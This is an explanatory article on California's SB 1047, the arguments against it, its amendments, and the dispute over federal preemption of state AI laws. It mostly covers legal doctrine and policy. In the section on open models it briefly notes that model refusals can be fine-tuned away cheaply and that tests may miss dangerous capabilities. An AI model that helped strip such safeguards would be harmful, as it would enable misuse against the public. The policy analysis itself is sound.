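# Industry opposition to California's SB 1047 and the push for federal preemption of state AI laws

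## Who can regulate AI in the United States, and what preemption means

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Many AI companies and investors opposed it, as did several members of Congress, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The White House and much of the industry then sought federal preemption of state AI laws, meaning that federal law would displace state law. According to Lori Trahan's *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), the House passed a budget bill in 2025 that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. She writes that the White House then tried to put the ban into a defense bill, failed, and ordered the Justice Department to act against states with their own AI laws. Trahan is a Democratic congresswoman who sponsors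 one of the later federal bills, so she has a stake in the dispute, but her account of the two votes matches the one in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025).

SB 1047 and its closest successors concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators usually identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 1047 and several later texts set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The developer is the company that builds or trains the model, and a deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, uses it in a product or a decision. Some of the other state laws in the dispute, most notably Colorado's, also put duties on deployers.

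### Why states legislate, and how far their laws reach

Congress has passed narrow AI statutes, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on intimate images published without consent, but no general one. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, found dozens of AI bills in the two chambers in mid-September 2026. Two weeks later, News From The States reported in *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on AI's electricity costs.

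Where Congress has not legislated on AI, states can regulate it themselves. Each state has a general power, called the police power, to govern for the health, safety and welfare of its people. The federal government has no such general power and must base every statute on a specific power granted by the Constitution, which for AI is chiefly the power to regulate interstate commerce. The Platte Institute's *Research Note* reports that all 50 states introduced AI bills over a two-year span and 38 enacted laws. The subjects include deepfakes, transparency and algorithmic discrimination.

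A California statute applies to anyone who offers something for sale in California, wherever the company has its offices, so it can affect how companies operate in other states even though it has no force there as such. The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of certain pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, and two groups of out-of-state producers sued. The Supreme Court let the ban stand, even for pigs that spend their lives in other states.

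The producers had relied on the "dormant Commerce Clause", a doctrine under which judges strike down state laws that unduly restrict interstate commerce, even if Congress has not acted. The decision narrowed that doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains that a state law that treats local and outside firms alike is not invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere.

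The analogy with AI is imperfect because a farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, while a developer typically trains a frontier model once and sells access to it across the country. A state's rules on training therefore have effects far beyond that state. When states pass different rules, one company must follow them all at the same time, which the industry calls a patchwork. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws burden interstate commerce so heavily that they are unconstitutional. Charlie Bullock, who writes for the legal research group LawAI, doubts in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that this argument would succeed against the state laws most often named as targets. He points out that even under an older and looser test from 1970, a judge may strike down an even-handed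 law only if its burden is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. To strike down an AI safety law under that test, a judge would have to reject the legislature's view that the law makes people safer.

### How federal law displaces state law

Companies that want relief from state rules are therefore better off if a federal law supports their position. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds the judges of every state to them. *The Supremacy Clause*, by Nelson and Roosevelt, recounts that James Madison and others at the 1787 convention wanted a stronger measure that would let Congress veto state laws, but the delegates refused and adopted the forerunner of the clause instead. Congress therefore cannot cancel a state statute just by disapproving of it. It has to enact a valid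 law, and if the parties disagree about that law's effect, a court decides whether it overrides the state law.

The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Preemption* (2023), distinguishes two general forms. In express preemption, Congress writes a clause that names the state laws it displaces. Small differences in wording determine how much state law the clause covers. The Supreme Court reads "related to" broadly and "covering" more narrowly. Where Congress has barred state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, a stricter state rule is preempted even if companies could easily obey both. In 2012, the Court applied such a clause to California's slaughterhouse rules.

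Implied preemption does not require a preemption clause, because courts infer it from a federal statute's structure and purpose. Sometimes a court infers that Congress has taken over a whole field, such as nuclear safety, in which case even state rules consistent with federal law are invalid. More often, the argument is that state and federal law conflict. One kind of conflict arises when nobody can obey both laws. The Supreme Court's example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state ban on avocados with less than 8 percent, which would prevent growers from legally selling any avocados in that state.

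Preemption also arises when a state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs claimed under state law that Honda had been negligent in designing a car without a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraints, partly to hold down costs and let the public get used to airbags. The Court held that a state duty to install an airbag would defeat that plan.

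Under the "presumption against preemption", judges are supposed to start by assuming that a federal law leaves the states' police powers alone unless Congress clearly intended otherwise. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and that lower courts have disagreed since 2016 about whether it still applies when a statute contains an express preemption clause.

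Congress also decides how much room to leave the states. Ceiling preemption bars states from going further than the federal rule, while floor preemption allows stricter state laws. Congress can limit ceiling preemption with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the preemption provision doesn't affect, though such clauses give less protection than their drafters may expect. The car-safety statute in *Geier* had a savings clause that preserved common-law liability, but the claim against Honda still failed. The Court read the clause as limiting only the express preemption provision and held that the claim was impliedly preempted.

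A federal agency can also preempt state law by regulation, but only with power that Congress has given it. The Supreme Court settled this in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, wanted state commissions to use its depreciation rules when setting local telephone rates, and its side argued that federal policy would suffer otherwise. The justices replied that an agency has no power to act until Congress confers some, and that it "may not confer power upon itself".

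An executive order is weaker still, because it is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. He can use it to send government lawyers to sue states or to tell agencies to look for legal authority they may already have. Bullock concludes that the order President Donald Trump signed in December 2025 did not and could not preempt any state AI law. The privacy group EPIC goes further, arguing that neither presidents nor agencies can erase these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is too strong as a general claim about agencies, given the 1986 ruling. It is closer to the truth for AI, since an agency would have to find its authority in an older statute that Congress wrote for another purpose.

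### One incident under four federal texts

Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and a federal rule allows 30 days for a report to a federal agency. A developer discovers an incident on 1 March.

| What Congress enacts | The state's 15-day rule | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rule as a ceiling | Void | 31 March, to the federal agency |
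| Federal rule as a floor | Stands | 16 March to the state, 31 March to the federal agency |
| Moratorium plus the federal rule | Suspended until the moratorium ends | 31 March, to the federal agency |
| Moratorium alone | Suspended until the moratorium ends | None |

If Congress sets a 30-day reporting deadline and writes nothing about state law, a judge would have to decide whether a shorter state deadline is preempted. A developer could comply with both by reporting to the state early, so the two rules would not be impossible to follow together. The obstacle argument would depend on why Congress chose 30 days. If it wanted engineers to have time to find the cause before anyone published an alarm, the case would resemble *Geier*. If 30 days was simply the longest delay Congress would tolerate, a shorter state deadline would not interfere with the federal purpose.

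A ceiling may still leave the state some room to act. The Supreme Court has allowed state requirements that parallel federal ones under some clauses barring requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, so the state might copy the 30-day rule and let injured people sue for damages when a developer breaks it. A floor protects only stricter state laws, so a developer subject to a 45-day state deadline would still have to meet the 30-day federal one.

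A moratorium bans making or enforcing state AI laws for a fixed time, with or without a federal rule in their place. In 2025 the House voted for one that had no federal safety rules to replace the state ones (last row of the table). Congress has at least some authority to bar all state law on a topic, according to Nelson and Roosevelt, but how much is debatable. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that forbade states to authorize sports betting, reasoning that Congress may regulate private conduct but may not dictate what state legislatures enact. A moratorium without a federal rule is open to a similar challenge.

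The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, instead paired federal rules with a three-year ban on state regulation of AI model development, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The wording would matter here too, because a court might have to decide whether a duty to report an incident after a model's release counts as regulating its development.

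### The participants, and what counts as leverage

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train the models that the frontier safety bills cover. Large technology firms, some of which are also frontier developers, have wider businesses to protect. Several of them backed the December 2025 order, according to the Platte Institute. Venture investors fund young companies and object to costs imposed on those companies. Andreessen Horowitz published a "roadmap" for federal AI legislation six days after Trump signed the order. Trade associations lobby for many firms at once, and they were arguing for national uniformity before the AI dispute began. In the airbag case, the US Chamber of Commerce told the Supreme Court that state common law was a poor way to set nationwide standards. Safety groups campaign for binding duties on developers, mostly because they worry about catastrophic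 harm. Governors, state legislators and state attorneys general write and enforce the state laws.

Neither AI companies nor state officials act as one bloc. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic told Newsom, after amendments, that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, both pushed back against the executive order. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported broad preemption to get rid of an AI law he had signed.

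Industry, civil society and labor all objected to the June 2026 draft. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors returned in July with a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed parts of the bill and criticized its lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

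People on several sides accuse each other of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Critics of the industry apply the term to weak rules that companies helped write, while opponents of safety laws apply it to strict rules that large developers can afford to follow and small rivals cannot. A leaked draft of the December 2025 order blamed state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", a phrase the White House cut before Trump signed the order.

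Leverage, the ability to change an official outcome, is a narrower idea than capture, which is a judgment about who gains and who loses from a rule. Leverage is hard to observe because no one can see what officials would have done without it. A governor who vetoes a bill after companies lobby him may have disliked it from the start. A sponsor who expects a fight may weaken a bill before introducing it, which gives companies a concession before they have lobbied anyone. Lobbyists also have reason to exaggerate their influence to clients, and their opponents have reason to exaggerate it to donors.

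The documents provide limited evidence of industry influence. The White House cut a passage criticizing SB 53, California's later frontier AI law, from the draft order. Bullock could say what the deletion might signal, but the two texts do not show who asked for it. JD Supra's *Trump Executive Order targets “Excessive” state AI laws* suggested watching how closely the administration's legislative proposals track the Andreessen Horowitz roadmap. That is a sensible way to test whether the administration and the firm agree, but showing that the firm influenced officials would also require some sign that they had planned something different, such as an earlier draft or a public commitment that they abandoned after the firm made its case.

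### Timeline

- February 2024: State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes the bill.
- 22 May 2025: The US House passes a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate removes the moratorium, 99 to 1.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws on the 11th, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, another frontier law, later in the month.
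- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan release the draft Great American AI Act.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier developers. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduce the FRONTIER Act, on the 23rd according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).
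- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both the House and the Senate.
- 1 December 2026: Trahan announces that she is revising the FRONTIER Act; Congress has still passed no general AI statute.

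## What SB 1047 would have required and how it was amended

SB 1047's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it with the backing of three advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Over the next six months, the legislature amended it ten times. Both chambers passed the final, enrolled version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and sent it to the governor.

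### Which models and which harms

A new model counted as a covered model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power for those operations cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) states that the most advanced models of June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, so the bill was aimed at models that nobody was yet known to have built.

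From 2027, the bill would have let California's Government Operations Agency raise or lower the operations threshold by regulation, but not the $100 million figure, which would have risen only with inflation. As computing became cheaper, a developer might have trained a model using 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and had no duties under the bill. The committee's staff accepted that lawmakers might have to revisit the figure if such models proved dangerous.

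A company could also become a developer by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer kept any responsibility the bill imposed. The staff doubted that the operations threshold was set at the right level. They cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). According to a leaked and possibly unreliable specification, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Someone could therefore change a model substantially without taking on any duties under the bill.

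Most of the duties concerned "critical harm" that a covered model caused or materially enabled. The definition included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
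- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties." It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that the bill would still cover, for example, harm from a model that pieced together obscure virology papers well enough for someone to release a bioweapon.

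### What developers had to do

Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and cybersecurity strong enough to protect the model from theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, how the tests allowed for later modifications by other people, and when the developer would shut the model down. The developer could choose the tests, but the protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

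The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. If it released an open model, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, it did not need a way to switch off copies on other people's computers. The developer also had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure that relied on the model.

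Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. To judge whether a company had taken it, a court could look at the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company followed it and how rigorously the company investigated risks. It could also compare the protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Because of that comparison, the standard would probably have stayed low unless the industry's practices improved.

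The developer had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first releasing a model or putting it to use, and every year after that. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the statement and assess what critical harms the model might cause and how likely the protocol was to fall short. The developer had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours.

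From 1 January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The Government Operations Agency would have had until January 2027 to issue binding rules for these audits, so the first audits could have taken place before the rules existed.

The whistleblower provisions would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. These workers could have gone to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules. They could also have reported a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law or the model was too small for the bill to cover. Each developer would have had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send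 monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

### Cloud providers and CalCompute

The bill would also have regulated operators of large computing clusters. It covered clusters whose machines had fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about eleven and a half days. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was and how it paid, and assess whether it meant to train one. Operators would have had to keep records of these checks for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing resources.

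The bill would also have begun work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers and startups. A 14-member consortium would have designed the cluster, which was to be established preferably within the University of California. This part of the bill would have taken effect only if the legislature later funded it in a budget.

### Penalties before and after harm

The Attorney General could sue a developer for violating the bill. The largest fines applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but the damage did not have to reach $500 million. These fines could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for any later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

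If a developer spent $200 million on computing power to train a model, it could have been fined up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for each later one. Salaries and data did not count toward these limits. The June version had counted all development costs except labor, so another $50 million spent on data would have raised the limits to $25 million and $75 million. The smallest cyberattack that met the definition of critical harm would have done $500 million of damage, 25 times the $20 million maximum for a first violation, so the company would have had more to fear from having to pay damages than from the fine.

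If a developer failed to write a protocol or hire an auditor, and nobody was hurt or in imminent danger, the percentage fine did not apply. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction ordering the developer to comply or stop. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury, which is a high bar, but Anthropic thought the power was broad enough to invite overreach.

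Cloud operators and auditors would have faced much smaller fines, capped at $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million in total for related violations.

A startup that spent $1 million fine-tuning an open model would not have had to write a safety protocol, undergo an audit or submit a compliance statement, and it would not have faced fines. The original developer might still have been responsible if its model had materially enabled a critical harm. The July version of the bill covered fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, regardless of cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as the bill's two thresholds for new models imply, then $1 million buys 10^24, a thirtieth of the July requirement, so the startup was already exempt. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum, which would have kept it exempt even if computing prices fell sharply or regulators lowered the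 operations threshold.

### Anthropic's July letter

The bill's last committee before the Assembly floor was Appropriations, chaired by Buffy Wicks. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to her that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made all the changes listed in its letter.

Anthropic objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to seek large penalties from a company for inadequate precautions before anything went wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months writing a similar policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic also argued that a new state agency that had never built frontier models might require the wrong precautions.

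Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but they could decide what went into it. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic accepted that courts would not hold a laptop maker responsible for a terrorist's use of a laptop, but argued that AI developers differ because they can train a model to refuse to take part.

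This approach leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know most about the models, but it relies on companies fearing liability enough to act in time. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which is broadly sympathetic to the bill, describes the change as the most significant amendment and says it considerably reduced the bill's protective power.

### The August amendments

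The Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11 to 3 on 15 August, with amendments that Wiener had accepted. Comparing the enrolled text with the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows the main changes.

| Subject | Before | After | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No division; the existing Government Operations Agency takes on its main tasks | Anthropic, among others worried about bureaucracy |
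| Annual filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no new criminal liability | Anthropic; the startup accelerator Y Combinator had campaigned against the perjury clause |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it | Caltech researchers had objected to the burden of proof; Anthropic proposed "reasonable care" as the test after a catastrophe |
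| Enforcement before harm | Civil penalties possible without any harm | Civil penalties only for harm or an imminent threat; injunctions still available | Anthropic |

The evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill is strongest for the changes to the regulator and to enforcement before harm. Anthropic asked for both changes in writing, the earlier draft shows that Wiener had planned something else, and he changed his plan within four weeks. The bill did not adopt Anthropic's exact wording on enforcement, which would have kept enforcement before harm for companies that failed to publish or follow a protocol, or lied about it. The enrolled text allowed an injunction in such cases, but allowed a percentage fine only if there was harm or an imminent threat.

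The origin of the reasonable-care change is less clear. Critics had complained that developers would have to prove their models safe, although the July text stated that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings suggests that this misreading contributed to the removal of "reasonable assurance", and that reasonable care was probably a less demanding but more predictable standard, since courts have applied it for centuries. Critics had also said that the bill's perjury provision could send developers to jail. Brookings expected its removal to have little practical effect, because prosecutors rarely bring perjury cases and must prove a deliberate lie.

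Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. They moved the start of required audits from 2028 to 2026. The July version had developers send their protocols to the new division, while the amended bill required them to publish redacted copies. The amendments also subjected auditors to binding rules, and to fines if they knowingly misrepresented their findings.

### Anthropic's August letter and the final votes

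On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic said it was not certain of this, and it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

The legislature met Anthropic about halfway. In line with the company's requests, it also dropped a requirement for uniform public pricing, removed model deletion from the list of remedies and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. It kept the checks on cloud customers, which Anthropic wanted to delete, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. It also kept the open-ended fourth category of critical harm. In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves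 Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, Wiener acknowledged that he had not accepted all of the company's changes.

The official history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists three floor votes. The Senate passed the original bill 32 to 1 on 21 May, the Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the Assembly's amendments 30 to 9 the next day. On the evening of the Assembly vote, Ghaffary (2024) reported a count of 41 to 9, a bare majority in the 80-seat chamber. Members probably added their votes afterwards. In the Senate, votes against the bill rose from one to nine even though the amendments had weakened it.

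The amendments did little to win over the other opponents. In a letter to the Assembly speaker on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Three days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), arguing that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal efforts. OpenAI also argued that AI regulation should be left to the federal government, according to ThePrint. Wiener could change the bill's penalties and regulator, but he could not satisfy opponents who did not want California to regulate frontier models at all.

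In August 2024, Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified approval, praising it for leaving the details of the safety protocol to the companies. But when it endorsed SB 53 a year after Newsom's veto, Anthropic wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier bill.

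## The arguments against SB 1047 and the replies

Companies, investors and members of Congress made most of the case against SB 1047 in letters to Wiener and other officials between June and August 2024. Many wrote before the August amendments, so some of their objections were accurate for the July text but not for the bill that Newsom vetoed. Meta, Microsoft and Google all sent long letters but said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

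### National security as a federal responsibility

On 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that the risk of AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a national security matter, and that federal bodies such as the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the US AI Safety Institute have the expertise to manage it. It also argued that if states competed for the same scarce specialists, every agency would have fewer of them. OpenAI added that policy on open models overlaps with export controls and investment rules, which it thought federal authorities should manage.

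Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is almost true. Kwon did mention the safety protocols and the enforcement powers of the Attorney General and a state Board of Frontier Models. But he objected to California holding those powers and did not argue that any particular duty was unworkable.

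Wiener also told several opponents that the bill asked the largest labs to do the safety testing they had already promised. Leading developers had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and more at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and OpenAI mentioned the first set with approval in its own letter. Wiener's reply is a good answer to anyone who says that testing is impossible or ruinously expensive, but it leaves out that the bill would have added outside audits and the threat of a lawsuit from the Attorney General, neither of which applied to the voluntary commitments.

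The argument about scarce expertise was weaker by the time OpenAI made it. The legislature had just dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill, developers would have run the tests themselves, and the state could have sought the largest fines only after harm or an imminent threat.

OpenAI proposed federal legislation instead. It had endorsed a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing and supported two others, on access to research computing and on AI education. As OpenAI described them, none of the three would have required a developer to test a model. A state that had taken OpenAI's advice would still be waiting for Congress more than two years later. Kwon also compared AI to the telephone, which he said the federal government primarily regulates. But state commissions set local telephone rates, a power the Supreme Court protected in the *Louisiana* case.

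### Liability and the science of testing

In a letter of 7 August, Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told Wiener that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee, 2024). She wrote that developers had no standardized evaluations for determining with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm, yet the bill would make them liable as if they did. Meta had similarly accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

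Lofgren overstated one of the bill's requirements when she wrote that companies would have to follow guidance from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The July text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required them only to "consider" it. Wiener replied to her on 11 August that NIST had recently issued a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models, and that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything.

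Her criticism applies better to another clause in the July text, which required each protocol to identify "specific tests and test results that would be sufficient" to provide reasonable assurance that the model and its modified copies posed no unreasonable risk. If no such tests existed, a developer could not honestly write that part of the protocol. The August change to reasonable care eased the problem, because a developer could then defend itself by showing that it had carefully used the available tests.

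Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, raised a problem that the amendments did not remove. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he imagined a developer who releases a model with safeguards it sincerely considers reasonable. Several years later, after opinion about AI has shifted, a prosecutor persuades a jury that they were inadequate. Under the final bill, a court could have compared the developer's protocol with those of its peers, which would have offered some protection against hindsight, but so few companies train models of this size that there would have been little to compare.

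Wiener's main answer on liability was that developers already faced it under ordinary tort law, which lets people injured by a model sue its developer, whatever the size of the company or the model. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied in a letter of 2 August that this liability is limited in practice, because software companies have contracts with their users and courts generally bar negligence claims for purely economic losses that a contract covers. This argument is less relevant to the bill's critical harms than to a customer's financial losses, where it may hold, because most victims of a bioweapon or an attack on the power grid would have no contract with the developer.

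The firm was right that the bill would create new penalties, and on this point Wiener overstated his case. On 1 July he had told the firm that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The 3 July version of the bill allowed fines for violations that had harmed nobody, and Anthropic objected to this later that month.

Lofgren also thought the bill focused on hypothetical dangers. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and plenty that AI was already spreading misinformation and discriminating against people. Later evidence has weakened her first point. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and a 2025 California State Senate press release quotes their finding that AI companies' own reporting showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories".

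Her doubts about testing have held up better. The companies' reports show that developers can detect some dangerous abilities, but the July text required tests that could give assurance that a model lacked them. As Brookings points out, it is hard to draw out everything a frontier model can do, so a model may pass a test and still have the ability it was tested for.

### Open models

Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what other people did with them. Small companies would lose the most, because they use powerful models that they could never afford to train. She cited a federal report from the previous month that advised against restricting open models for the time being. Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", and Mozilla (2024), writing with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, asked for a "tailored and proportionate"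 division of responsibility.

Critics also objected to the shutdown requirement, which they called a kill switch. A developer cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so a duty to do so would prevent it from publishing the model's weights. Wiener insisted that the duty had only ever applied to models in the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the text was less clear. The July definition of a full shutdown listed "a covered model" separately from all derivatives "controlled by a developer", so the control limit seemed to apply only to derivatives. However, the bill also counted an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, which supports Wiener's reading.

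The August amendments extended the limit on the shutdown duty to covered models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists this among the changes that reflected open-source developers' concerns. After that, nothing in the bill's text supported the claim that the shutdown duty would outlaw open models.

Lofgren's second objection to the kill switch was that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. Andreessen Horowitz added that startups might suddenly lose access if the Attorney General ordered a shutdown. Under the July text, the Attorney General would have needed a court order, which a court could grant only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. A startup that pays for access to a model on the developer's own servers already runs the risk that the developer will cut it off.

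Liability for modified copies was the more serious problem, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains. A company such as Meta trains its models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bombs. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the refusals away. Brookings says this took 45 minutes and less than $2.50 with the open models of 2024. Because the bill held the original developer responsible for most modified copies, Meta's lawyers might have concluded that the only safe course was to keep the weights private. The article also argues that a developer probably could not have defended itself by showing that its model did more good than harm, for example by helping many more people repair software than attack it.

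Some supporters accepted that the bill might stop a release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told Understanding AI that if it did, that was a sign that someone should have stopped the release.

His position is easier to defend than it sounds, because the duty depended on what the model could do. If Meta had trained a model large enough for the bill to cover, removed its refusals in testing, and found that it gave a would-be bioweapon maker nothing beyond what an ordinary person could look up, Meta could have published it. If the altered model had given real help, Meta would have known that its safeguards would not survive publication, and a jury might well have found the release unreasonable. The bill would have discouraged the release of dangerous open models, and probably of some borderline ones that cautious lawyers did not want to defend. That is a smaller effect than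 Lofgren predicted, which was that developers would stop releasing open models altogether.

SB 1047 would not have covered any open model of the time. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold of 10^26. But Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to Llama would have passed the threshold in about eight months, so the concern about Meta's next models was reasonable.

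In their letter of 19 August, after the main amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that restricting open models in California would not keep them out of the state, because Californians could download models published elsewhere. They wanted the federal government to instead control the physical tools needed to make weapons. Their point about downloads is strong for developers with no business in California, including many foreign ones. It is a reason to think the bill would have improved safety less, but it does not show that the bill would have harmed open development.

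### Startups

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would burden startups despite its $100 million threshold. It claimed that even young AI companies routinely have training costs above that figure, citing the many that had raised more than $100 million from investors. But a company that raises $100 million does not necessarily spend it all on computing power for one model. One that did would hardly be a small business, though it might still call itself a startup.

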